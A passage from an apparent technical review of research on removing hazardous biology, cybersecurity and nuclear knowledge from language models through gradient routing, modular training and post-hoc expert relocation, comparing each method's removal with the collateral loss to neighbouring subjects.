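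The variants that Shilov and colleagues tested give some idea of what might happen. They compared the following versions on the same Wikipedia task.

| Version | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient routing | Masks activation gradients, in some layers only | Trade-off similar to the weak filter, but very slow learning |
| Activation masking | Switches off the non-reserved parameters when the model reads biology | Trade-off similar to the weak filter, with slower learning |
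| SGTM with joint projections | Lets biology update the matrices that carry results out of each MLP and attention layer | Lower retain loss than SGTM, but a worse trade-off than either filter |
| SGTM with joint attention | Lets biology update all of the attention layers and the second MLP matrix | Lower retain loss than SGTM, but a worse trade-off than either filter |

The original method needed the whole training run to reach about the same losses that the weak filter reached in a fifth of the run. This supports the argument for masking parameter gradients, but the two methods also mask different numbers of layers, so the activation masks may not explain the whole gap. The joint-attention version closely resembles the method in *Memorization Sinks*.

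The two joint versions are weaker forms of SGTM, and they kept more general and neighbouring knowledge. But they also let so much biology knowledge into the shared parameters that both filters removed more of it at equal retain loss. SGTM's lead over filtering therefore seems to depend on strict masking, and loosening the masks in these ways is not a promising way to reduce collateral loss. Other ways of weakening SGTM might work better, such as applying it for only part of the training, as Wybitul and colleagues did, and then deleting the reserved parameters.

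### How much of the extra removal lasts?

The relearning test casts some doubt on SGTM's lead in biology loss. Shilov and colleagues trained each model further on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model after unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
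| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM lasted seven times as long as RMU, which is good evidence that ablation removed most of the knowledge instead of hiding it. The high average error on biology text also supports this, because it came from moderate increases across many tokens rather than a few extreme values.

The difference between SGTM and the weak filter is much smaller, with SGTM taking 350 steps and the weak filter 325. When the researchers repeated the test with less-trained filtered models, whose general loss was close to SGTM's, SGTM recovered in about the same number of steps as the weak filter. Its biology loss also fell faster at first. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had erased some of the biology only superficially.

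If removal is measured by relearning, the weak filter removed about as much biology as SGTM and lost less of everything else. The loss plots suggest the opposite. But the relearning test may not be sensitive enough to separate two thorough methods. For both filters and for SGTM, recovery took more than 60% of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the whole Wikipedia collection. All of these models were close to learning the subject again from scratch, and a smaller sample of biology text might have revealed differences that don't show up at 90 million tokens.

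### What the model knew before deletion

Much of the biology that SGTM appears to delete was never in the model. Before ablation, the SGTM model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, making it equivalent in that domain to an unfiltered model of about 98 million parameters. The reserved group was small, and the shared parameters, including the embeddings, couldn't adapt to biology articles. Like a filter, SGTM keeps most of the knowledge from forming. Ablation then deletes part of what did form.

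Shilov and colleagues reduced this early penalty to 30% by reserving more parameters (256 hidden units per block) and loosening the masks so that biology data could also update the embeddings and second MLP matrices. Before ablation, the model was 3% behind the unfiltered one on neighbouring knowledge and 1% ahead on general knowledge. Ablation then raised the biology penalty to 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter.

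The strict setting removes more biology than the weak filter and the loose setting removes less, so an intermediate setting should remove the same amount. Measuring the penalty on neighbouring knowledge at that setting, after ablation, would provide the missing matched comparison. The result would still come from a small model and a forget domain that makes up 3.7% of the text, a larger share than Shilov and colleagues expect hazardous material to have in practice. With a rarer subject, the shared parameters would miss fewer updates, which should make the general penalty smaller. The effect on neighbouring knowledge is harder to predict because it depends on both the amount of text and how much the subjects overlap.

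## What is lost when virology, cybersecurity and nuclear texts are routed out?

Shilov and colleagues routed an encyclopaedia subject out of a small model. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues applied the same idea to research papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives each subject its own module, so a developer can delete any combination of subjects after a single training run. On general text, their 800-million-parameter model did about as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 96% of its training. The equivalent figure for models trained separately on filtered data was 99%. Roland and colleagues had no test for ordinary biology, so it is unknown whether performance fell more there than on general text.

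### A core and its removable modules

GRAM adds small groups of neurons to the MLP in every layer of a standard network, one group per subject. Everything else, including the embeddings and the attention heads, belongs to the core. If $E_1$ is the core MLP and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the modules, the output of a layer for the input $h$ is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h),$$

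where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Deleting the virology module fixes its $m_i$ at 0. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts are on and which parts learn.

| Batch | Parts used to predict | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text, usually | Core | Core |
| General text, with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
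| Virology, with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |
| Virology, otherwise | Core and virology module | Virology module |

The setting $p_{\text{as}}$ controls how strictly the training isolates each subject. At 0, the core never learns from virology papers, and at 1 it learns from all of them. $p_{\text{cr}}$ controls how often the core trains on general text with a module switched on, so that it learns to work whether or not the developer keeps the modules.

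In the 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues set $p_{\text{as}}$ to 0.5 and $p_{\text{cr}}$ to 0.2, and sampled the specialist text three or four times as often as its share of the data. The core therefore learned from about one and a half passes' worth of virology papers, compared with one pass for an ordinary model. With GRAM, deleting the virology module still removed nearly as much virology knowledge as filtering did. A plausible reason is absorption, since the module is on whenever the core trains on these papers.

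### The 800-million-parameter models

The training data consisted of about 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp, which isn't hazardous, stands in for a niche or private body of code.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtered models, each trained from scratch on the general text plus at most one specialist subject. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model towards random guesses on text from the subjects it is meant to forget. The table gives compute ratios averaged over five configurations, one with no specialist subject and four with one each.

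| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Subjects removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM's general score is 0.03 below that of the filtered models, which is less than the margins of error of 0.04 to 0.05. Some loss would be unsurprising even if the modules did not interfere with each other, because sampling the specialist text more often displaced about 360 million tokens of general text, or 2% of the total.

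GRAM removed slightly less than filtering. The difference was clearer after relearning, in which the researchers trained the models on a little forget-domain text, because the gap of 0.05 then exceeded the margins of error. MaxEnt appeared to remove the most before relearning, but relearning restored most of what it had suppressed.

GRAM's large lead on the subjects it kept, 0.97 against 0.82, is probably weak evidence about filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four subjects, because knowledge of one can help with another. But GRAM also trained on each subject three or four times as often as the filtered models did, which could produce the same lead.

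### Removal by subject

The average for removed subjects hides large differences. With only the virology module on, the GRAM model had these compute ratios:

| Text | Module | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| General text | None needed | 0.96 |
| Virology | On | 0.99 |
| Cybersecurity | Off | 0.76 |
| Nuclear physics | Off | 0.65 |
| Lisp | Off | 0.07 |

Without its cybersecurity module, the model still predicted security papers as well as an unfiltered model three quarters of the way through training. Almost all knowledge of Lisp was lost, probably because its syntax is unlike that of most other languages and the model could learn little of it from the rest of the data.

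The published averages also allow an estimate for virology. If a subject's score with its module off doesn't depend on which other modules are on, the average over the five configurations equals the simple average over the four subjects. Virology's score is then

$$4 \times 0.543 - 0.760 - 0.650 - 0.070 \approx 0.69.$$

A similar calculation for the filtered models gives about 0.65. Without Lisp, GRAM's average for removed subjects rises from 0.54 to 0.70. The experiment therefore shows a small loss on general text and fairly modest removal of the three safety-relevant subjects.

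Filtering did little better than routing, so the modest removal isn't mainly a failure of routing. Roland and colleagues label whole data sets, so a web page that explains influenza or computer passwords counts as general text. Both methods took out the specialist papers but left educational pages on the same subjects. This boundary might be right for some developers because it spares basic virology, but it also makes a low collateral loss easier to achieve. A developer who wanted to remove more would have to route some of those web pages too, and many of them also teach ordinary biology.

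### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes to see how the results change with scale. They increased the training text roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and kept the specialist text at 1% of the general text. The scores below are for models that keep virology and remove the other three subjects. In each cell, the filtered model's compute ratio comes first and GRAM's second.

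| Parameters | General text | Virology, kept | Subjects removed | Subjects removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.927 / 0.921 | 0.902 / 0.939 | 0.665 / 0.704 | 1.051 / 1.089 |
| 100 million | 0.917 / 0.897 | 0.915 / 0.953 | 0.581 / 0.599 | 0.945 / 0.987 |
| 200 million | 0.912 / 0.900 | 0.931 / 0.956 | 0.540 / 0.567 | 0.787 / 0.843 |
| 400 million | 0.937 / 0.913 | 0.885 / 0.984 | 0.500 / 0.517 | 0.661 / 0.719 |
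| 800 million | 0.991 / 0.960 | 0.907 / 0.985 | 0.491 / 0.494 | 0.579 / 0.613 |
| 2 billion | 0.969 / 0.943 | 0.962 / 1.018 | 0.427 / 0.434 | 0.474 / 0.502 |
| 5 billion | 0.977 / 0.957 | 1.006 / 1.506 | 0.419 / 0.420 | 0.449 / 0.448 |

At every size, GRAM did slightly worse than filtering on general text and also removed slightly less of the hazardous knowledge. Matching the amount removed more closely therefore wouldn't reverse the ranking unless GRAM got better at general text as it removed more. Each difference is small, and most could be chance. The agreement across seven sizes makes a real difference more likely, although all the GRAM runs share the same oversampling, which could explain much of that agreement. GRAM's advantage is that one training run produces every configuration, while filtering needs a new run for each.

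The general score doesn't appear to fall as the models grow, while the score on removed subjects drops from 0.70 to 0.42. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns the general structure of language, which it can pick up from any text. In a larger model, more of the improvement on security papers comes from facts about security, which the remaining text doesn't supply.

The researchers note that their larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, so a lower ratio doesn't mean that a larger model has less hazardous knowledge. At 5 billion parameters, a ratio of 0.42 corresponds to an unfiltered model trained on about 42 billion tokens, while the whole training run at 800 million parameters used about 16 billion.

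Some of the apparent gain in resistance to relearning comes from the fixed size of the relearning sample. The sample is about a fifth the size of the text on each subject that the unfiltered 50-million-parameter model was trained on, but only 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model.

### The odd result at 5 billion parameters

GRAM's score of 1.506 on virology would mean that the model did as well on virology as an unfiltered model trained for 50% longer. Roland and colleagues attribute the high score to a change in how they assembled their batches.

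A large batch doesn't fit into a computer's memory, so the program processes it in pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. In most GRAM and filtering runs below 5 billion parameters, all the pieces of a batch followed the same route, so each update came entirely from general text or entirely from one specialist subject. The unfiltered models always trained on mixed batches. The researchers measured the effect of this difference at 200 million parameters, with one run per setting.

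| Model | Batches | General text | Specialist subjects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unfiltered | Single route | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| GRAM, no oversampling | Single route | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GRAM, no oversampling | Mixed | 0.99 | 1.11 |

An ordinary model lost 5% on general text and 24% on specialist subjects from training on unmixed batches, even with nothing removed. The researchers oversampled the specialist text in GRAM to compensate. At 5 billion parameters they switched to mixed batches but kept the oversampling, so the model learned more virology than they intended. They believe the correct setting would bring its virology score close to the filtered model's and raise its general score very slightly.

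Any shortfall from 1.00 in the smaller runs reflects both the removal and the unmixed batches, so the filtered models are a fairer reference for GRAM than the unfiltered one. The unmixed batches probably also explain part of the low score of 0.82 for subjects kept by filtering. With mixed batches and no oversampling, GRAM's loss on general text shrank to about 1%. If that result holds in repeated runs and at larger sizes, routing removes almost no general knowledge when the routed text is only 1% of the data.

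### Stricter isolation on children's stories

A single setting for GRAM can't show how collateral loss changes with removal, so Roland and colleagues trained models of 26 million parameters on 2 million computer-generated children's stories, each with one of 48 topics. They gave modules to four of the topics (deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions).

The printed stories show fewer signs of damage than the earlier ones from Cloud and colleagues, in which routing left gaps where words like "tree" belonged. Given a prompt about a boy who wakes to a strange whirring noise, the unfiltered model continued with a spaceship and a green alien. With the alien module off, GRAM wrote a fluent story about tiny robots working in the fields. The core-only filtered model's story also included a robot.

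How much knowledge the researchers could remove depended mostly on the topic. With all four modules off, the compute ratio fell to 0.61 for deadlines and 0.69 for aliens, but stayed at 0.90 for bygone eras and 0.85 for cultural traditions. The filtered model's scores were within 0.03 of these. Stories on other topics presumably mention grandparents, festivals and old castles often enough for the model to learn most of what it would have learned from the missing stories.

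Roland and colleagues then varied $p_{\text{as}}$, the probability that a batch of routed stories also updates the core, while keeping $p_{\text{cr}}$ at 0.5.

| Share of routed batches that update the core | Core | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
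| Separate filtered models, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

All the scores rise when the routed stories update the core more often, because the core learns more general English but also more about aliens. Going from no updates to updates on every batch raises the core score by 0.07 and the score on removed topics by 0.20. A developer who reduces the collateral loss this way therefore also removes less of the targeted knowledge.

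The table also allows a rough comparison of GRAM and filtering at the same level of removal. The filtered models score 0.78 on removed topics. Linear interpolation between GRAM's results at the 30% and 100% settings gives a core score of about 0.94 at that level, compared with 0.96 for filtering. The margins of error are 0.015 to 0.03, so this is only weak evidence that filtering loses less.

At 0%, GRAM scores 0.69 against 0.78 for filtering, probably because the GRAM model was worse at predicting stories in general, including stories about aliens. The lower score is unlikely to mean that GRAM removed more knowledge, since the core learned nothing from the routed stories in either case.

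### The cost of keeping the modules optional

Much of GRAM's loss on ordinary stories comes from the other setting, $p_{\text{cr}}$. When the core always trained on general stories with the modules off, it scored 0.98 after all four modules were deleted, compared with 0.95 for the filtered model with no special topics. Removal was about the same for both, with a score of 0.77 on the removed topics. This is the study's best result for routing, because GRAM lost less on ordinary stories at equal removal. GRAM could have learned some general English from the routed stories, which the filtered model never read. But GRAM also recovered slightly more after relearning, scoring 0.90 against about 0.87 for filtering, so part of its lead may come from slightly shallower removal.

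But the core scored only 0.87 on general stories when one module stayed on, because the modules had never trained on general text and interfered with it. With $p_{\text{cr}}$ raised to between 0.4 and 0.8, the core scored about 0.93 both with one module on and with all modules deleted. At $p_{\text{cr}} = 1$, the core always had a module to rely on, and its score with all modules deleted fell to 0.79. Cloud and colleagues had to repair the same kind of dependence after ablation.

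The best setting therefore depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. A company that plans to publish it with every hazardous module deleted could set $p_{\text{cr}}$ near 0 and avoid most of the loss, but one that plans to sell it with different modules to different customers has to accept a somewhat weaker core. The later section on vetted access covers how well several modules work together. Roland and colleagues haven't repeated this sweep on virology or cybersecurity, so the advantage over filtering found with children's stories might not hold for those subjects.

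The number of modules seems to matter less. When the researchers held the routed stories at 20% of the training text and split them among 4 to 20 topics, the core score stayed at about 0.88. It was 0.94 in the main story experiment, where routed topics took up less of the training. The total amount of routed text may therefore predict collateral loss better than the number of topics.

### Ordinary biology has no score

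The general score of 0.96 covers a mixture of text, so damage to the model's knowledge of biology could go unnoticed. Educational web pages made up 83% of the general training text, computer code 15%, and general scientific papers from arXiv only 1%.

The source of the virology papers makes the gap more serious. Roland and colleagues added general arXiv papers to the core data so that the specialist modules wouldn't simply learn the format of a scientific paper. This works for cybersecurity, because those papers also come from arXiv. But the virology papers come from Europe PMC, a repository of biomedical literature, and the core data include no papers from there. The model is therefore likely to use the virology module to store anything typical of biomedical papers, such as how they describe a cell culture or report a clinical trial. Deleting the module could remove some of that knowledge,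 and the test would count the loss as successful removal of virology.

The researchers' example suggests how this could happen. They took a sentence about how the herpes simplex virus stays dormant and marked the words that became harder to predict without virology training. Besides "viral" and "latency", these included "expression", the ordinary term for a cell or virus using a gene. Geneticists and cancer researchers use it constantly. A single sentence chosen as an illustration can't show that the model also predicts "expression" less well in a paper on cancer, but that would be easy to check.

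The 800-million-parameter GRAM model may lose less neighbouring knowledge than the model in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, where the reserved parameters were on for nine tenths of the neighbouring articles. In GRAM, a random module was on for 20% of the general batches, so the virology module was on for about 5%. The core therefore had to learn to predict a web page about antibodies mostly without that module. The difference in loss could be considerable, but nobody has measured it.

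The missing experiment is to measure a finished GRAM model's loss on immunology, genetics and cell biology papers with the virology module on and off. The loss with the module off could then be compared with that of a filtered model. Any deficit that both share, relative to GRAM with the module on, comes from never learning virology in the core, while an extra deficit in GRAM would mean that the module had absorbed harmless biology.

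### What counts as cybersecurity

The cybersecurity data consist of arXiv papers on security and cryptography, networking, and operating systems. Much of this work has nothing to do with attacks. The forget domain includes papers on how a phone shares its processor between apps or how a network avoids congestion, along with papers on breaking into servers. The security papers often explain how to protect a system. The removal score improves when the model gets worse at any of these subjects.

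A ratio of 0.76 therefore doesn't show whether the model lost the knowledge an attacker needs or the knowledge an engineer needs to run a network. In the worst case, hazardous skills survive because the model learns them from general code and web pages, while specialist knowledge of networking disappears. Separate scores for attack, defence, networking and operating systems would show whether this happened. The nuclear papers, which come from arXiv and the US Department of Energy's research repository, raise a similar problem because nuclear physics also includes work on reactors and the structure of atomic nuclei.

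All these results are prediction losses. Anthropic lists the lack of tests on practical tasks as a limitation of the study and hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models. The effect of training a GRAM model to follow instructions is also unknown. Roland and colleagues think it could either strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and its modules. If general knowledge moved into a module during that training, deleting the module would also remove that knowledge, and none of the present scores include this loss.

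### Removing one source instead of a subject

A related method from June 2026 shows more directly what happens to neighbouring facts. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source that a developer might later want to remove. Their models, called NULLs, have shared neurons that are always on and a large pool of extra neurons. Each layer of their 1-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 in the pool. An article's title selects 100 neurons from the pool, and the rest of the pool stays off while the model trains on that article.

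Unlike a strictly routed core, the shared neurons learn from every article, but they receive conflicting updates from millions of them. The 100 neurons selected for each article receive far fewer, so they tend to be the first to learn a fact that appears only in that article. This leaves little error for the shared neurons to learn from. Facts that many articles repeat build up in the shared neurons. To remove an article, the developer replaces its selection of neurons with that of the most similar article.

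Ghosal and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank questions to test which facts a model loses when an article is removed. For each question, they divided the probability the model gave to the correct answer by its average probability for plausible wrong answers, after adjusting for length. Removing an article sharply lowered this ratio for most facts found only in that article but hardly changed it for facts that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods that modify a finished model degraded the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones.

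General ability also held up on four multiple-choice tests.

| Test | NULLs | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Average | 56.0% | 55.5% |

The differences are about as large as the statistical uncertainty, which is between 0.9 and 1.6 points for each score. WinoGrande adds little evidence, since guessing would get 50%. The comparison shows that the design itself causes almost no loss of general ability, but it doesn't show what would happen after a developer removed thousands of related articles.

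The method keeps facts that appear in several sources. This suits a copyright or privacy request, but it leaves a dangerous fact in place if several virology articles repeat it. A developer could define all of virology as one source, much as Ghosal and colleagues did with the seven Harry Potter books in a second experiment. Removing the books left the model with about the same loss on their text as if it had never trained on them. But few facts about Hogwarts are needed to understand other subjects. With virology as a single source, facts that also appear in immunology texts would probably stay in the shared neurons. That would protect neighbouring knowledge, but it would also preserve any hazardous facts that the two subjects share.

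## Can a subject be routed out of a model that is already trained?

A developer may discover a dangerous capability only after training a model, when it is too late to mask tokens or route gradients during pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues showed in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) that a developer can still gather much of a finished model's knowledge of a subject into removable parts. Their method, REX, lowered three large open models' scores on hazardous biology questions to within 9 percentage points of guessing, but the models' scores on ordinary biology and health questions also fell by 20 to 22 points.

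### Why the knowledge is hard to find

Routing during pretraining determines which parameters will store a subject before the model learns it. In a model that is already trained, the developer first has to find the parameters that store the subject, and harmless skills use many of the same parameters.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, measured how well existing unlearning methods locate the weights that store the information to be removed. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, using gradient masks to confine each group's details to its own random 5% of the weights. They then applied three unlearning methods to half of the groups and checked which weights changed. They scored each method by the probability that a weight from the right place ranks above one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the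 smaller model, the best method scored 0.515.

A simple method scored 0.915 when the researchers specified which weights to edit. It removed the email addresses at least as thoroughly as the best of the other methods and did less harm to general ability. Part of the collateral loss from unlearning therefore seems to come from editing the wrong weights. But an invented person's email address is an easy case, because nothing else in the model depends on it. Virology is harder, because some of the weights it uses are also needed for immunology, and locating them exactly would not change that.

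### Moving knowledge into new experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks, called experts, instead of a single large MLP. A router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Jin and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2, which have 256 experts per layer, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 128. All three models use eight experts per layer for each token.

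The hazardous text came from the biology and cybersecurity collections released with WMDP, and the general text from FineWeb-Edu. REX has six steps:

1. Count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous and on general text. In every layer, select the eight experts with the largest difference, $\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$. Counting hazardous text alone would mostly select experts that are busy on all text.
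2. Copy these eight as new experts, and shrink the originals to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their strength. Setting them to zero would severely damage general ability.
3. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text only the original ones. The new experts stay off during general text, so the originals learn to work without them. The router learns from both, while the attention layers and embeddings stay frozen.
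4. During this training, add two penalties that push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
5. Delete the new experts.
6. Apply a light version of RMU to the remaining experts, to scramble the hazardous knowledge that deletion missed.

In four of the six experiments (three models, two subjects), the researchers set the learning rate of the new experts to zero, so these copies of the original experts learned nothing. "Relocation" in those runs means that the copies kept what the originals had held, while the weakened originals lost some of it. Deleting the copies then removes whatever the originals failed to keep or relearn from general text, which can include harmless biology.

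### What the neighbouring subjects lost

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original model and for the model after all six steps. Random guessing would score 25% in every column. The neighbouring subjects are MMLU's ten biology and health subjects for biology and its four computer science subjects for cybersecurity.

| Model and target | WMDP | MMLU | Neighbouring subjects | Other MMLU subjects |
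|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 → 32.4 | 82.4 → 77.2 | 86.9 → 66.9 | 81.7 → 79.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 → 29.6 | 85.0 → 81.0 | 88.7 → 68.2 | 84.4 → 83.2 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 → 33.6 | 74.3 → 68.7 | 81.5 → 59.8 | 73.1 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 → 28.2 | 82.4 → 80.7 | 81.8 → 58.5 | 82.5 → 81.4 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 → 26.3 | 85.0 → 84.1 | 87.4 → 72.1 | 85.0 → 84.4 |
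| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 → 29.4 | 74.3 → 71.9 | 69.7 → 47.3 | 74.5 → 72.7 |

In Qwen3.5, REX removed 87% of the original model's above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology, 32% on neighbouring subjects and 5% on everything else. The abstract gives an MMLU change of less than 3 points for the same model, but this is the difference between the prepared model with and without its new experts. Compared with the original model, MMLU falls by 5.2 points.

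Some of the loss in neighbouring subjects is intended, because the ten biology and health subjects include virology. But virology has 166 of the group's roughly 2,100 questions, so even if the model were reduced to guessing on all of them, the group's score would fall by about 5 points. Most of the 20-point loss must come from subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and clinical knowledge.

It is impossible to tell how much ordinary computer science knowledge the models lost when cybersecurity was routed out, because there is no separate score for each subject. Computer security makes up about a quarter of the roughly 400 computer science questions. If the models could only guess on those, that alone would explain about 14 of the 23 points that Qwen3.5 lost and nearly all of the 15 that Intern-S2 lost.

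The scores after each stage show where the losses arise. For Qwen3.5 and biology they were:

| Stage | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After training with the new experts | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| After deleting the new experts | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| After cleanup with RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |

The drop in WMDP depends on which experts are deleted. When Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 instead, MMLU fell by about the same amount but WMDP hardly changed. Still, the cleanup accounts for more of the final removal than the deletion does, and it lowers MMLU less.

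Cleanup alone, applied to the original Intern-S2, lowered the WMDP biology score to 33.3%, less than 4 points above REX, and left the neighbouring subjects at 85.8%, compared with 68.2% under REX. Judged by exam scores, REX therefore lost far more benign knowledge for nearly the same removal. The researchers argue that cleanup alone suppresses answers to hazardous questions but leaves the knowledge in place, whereas deletion removes it along with neighbouring knowledge. When they later trained both models to follow instructions, the hazardous score stayed much lower with REX, which supports this explanation. The two methods therefore probably removed different amounts of knowledge despite their similar WMDP scores.

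Removing a subject after training can damage unrelated abilities. On Gemma 4, a separately tuned RMU baseline scored 29.2% on WMDP biology, where lower is better, and 60.4% on the neighbouring subjects. REX scored 33.6% and 59.8%. RMU did slightly better on both, but it lost 7 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, while REX lost 1.

### How far these tests reach

REX is one of the few methods tested on hazardous-knowledge questions with models strong enough to answer them. The original models get more than 80% of the neighbouring biology questions right, so their scores can drop noticeably if benign knowledge is lost, unlike those of the small models used in most filtering and routing experiments. However, each setting had only one training run.

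Scores mostly changed little on the other tests of harmless abilities, which cover school science, common sense, arithmetic word problems and following instructions. The one large exception was that removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4 lowered its score on the arithmetic problems from 71.4% to 53.6%. Instruction training raised this to 69.9%. It also narrowed the gap in neighbouring biology, where Qwen3.5 finished at 72.8%, still 14 points below the original, with a WMDP score of 42.8%.

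None of these tests measures whether a model can explain a vaccine trial, interpret a laboratory result, write working code or find the cause of a security fault. A model can also pick the right option in a multiple-choice test even when it can no longer write the answer itself.

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) shows how large that gap can be. The researchers examined a 7-billion-parameter model from which the WMDP team had removed hazardous biology with RMU. They took 200 samples of the forget-domain text, extracted five keywords from each, and had a language model write harmless questions around those keywords. They discarded invalid questions and any that the forget-domain text might answer, which left 105. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

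| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| Average grade on the 105 harmless questions | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Share of those answers with the lowest grade | 0% | 45.7% |

The lowest grade usually meant an incomplete or meaningless answer. The edited model could not, for instance, coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry, which is a harmless question a student could ask. The 1.1-point fall on MMLU does not reveal this problem.

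Ko and colleagues also report a failure rate of 98.7% on 75 questions that they found by training a second model to search for bad answers. Because they searched for failures, the rate is evidence that such questions exist but doesn't measure how often a user would meet one. Even the 45.7% may overstate the loss of knowledge, because a model scrambled by RMU can fail to express facts it still holds, though the answer is useless to the user either way. REX uses RMU for its last step, and Jin and colleagues did not test it on open-ended biology questions. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model that answers questions about images.

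Averages also don't show how damage spreads. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, used gradient ascent to remove groups of Wikipedia passages from an 8-billion-parameter model, and wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the removed passages, 3.6 on other passages about the same subject and 2.9 on unrelated subjects. This crude method therefore damaged unrelated subjects almost as much as the remaining passages on the same subject. REX is much more selective. When it removes biology, the neighbouring subjects account for 57% to 75% of the fall in MMLU, although they supply 15% of the questions. When it removes cybersecurity, they account for 27% to 46% of the fall and supply 3% of the questions.

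### The November 2026 sweep

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested a range of existing editing methods on trained models of 67 million to 8 billion parameters. As harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, they tried to remove the programming language Perl and facts about geography, film directors, Harry Potter and Ireland. No method removed its target durably while leaving related skills intact.

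The Perl experiment shows the effect on harmless knowledge most clearly, because the researchers ran the model's programs instead of grading multiple-choice answers. They allowed the share of working programs to fall by at most 10 percentage points in either Python or Bash, and the loss on general text to rise by at most 0.05.

With RMU applied to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of Perl problems solved declined slowly from 94%, then dropped from 46% to 11% within six training steps, so a developer has almost no time to stop between removing too little and doing too much damage. RepNoise, which pushes the model's representation of the target towards random noise, was even more abrupt, and Bash performance later fell by 20 to 25 points. In another set of five runs with RMU on all layers, three exceeded the Bash limit before they reached the Perl target. Adding Bash examples to the text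 that the edit was supposed to protect didn't help, and all five further runs exceeded the limit.

Edits to one layer stayed within the limits in all five runs, but the target was to remove only about half of the Perl ability, and the removal was shallow. Wider edits stayed within the limits in at most two of five runs.

Proud and Fram then tested whether finding the knowledge first would make the edits more precise. They tried four ways of doing so.

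| Method | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split the weights into components, and delete those that hold a fact | 34 general facts, 67-million-parameter model | Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text |
| Split only some layers in this way | Film directors, 1.7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy fell from 90% to between 66% and 70% before neighbouring film facts suffered |
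| Edit the internal features linked to a concept | Harry Potter and Ireland, 2-billion-parameter model | Inconclusive, because edits to some random features appeared similarly durable |
| Reset the embeddings of named people and places | 27 general facts, 67-million-parameter model | Recall fell to 6%, but the method needs a separate token for each name, which most models lack |

In the film-director test, RMU without localisation removed about 70 points of accuracy, far more than the targeted edit did. But the researchers didn't measure how much harmless knowledge was lost at that level of removal, so the comparison doesn't show which method loses less of it when both remove the same amount of target knowledge. The sweep showed no clear gain from locating knowledge first, but it doesn't rule one out.

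These results are compatible with REX's. All four methods in the table look for knowledge where pretraining left it, while REX creates new experts and trains the rest of the model to work without them. Boglioni and colleagues' experiment also suggests that editing works well when the developer knows the location in advance. The sweep included no mixture-of-experts models, and its tests of working code were stricter than any test Jin and colleagues used to measure harmless knowledge. Running REX with Perl as the target and then executing the model's Python and Bash programs would make the two studies comparable.

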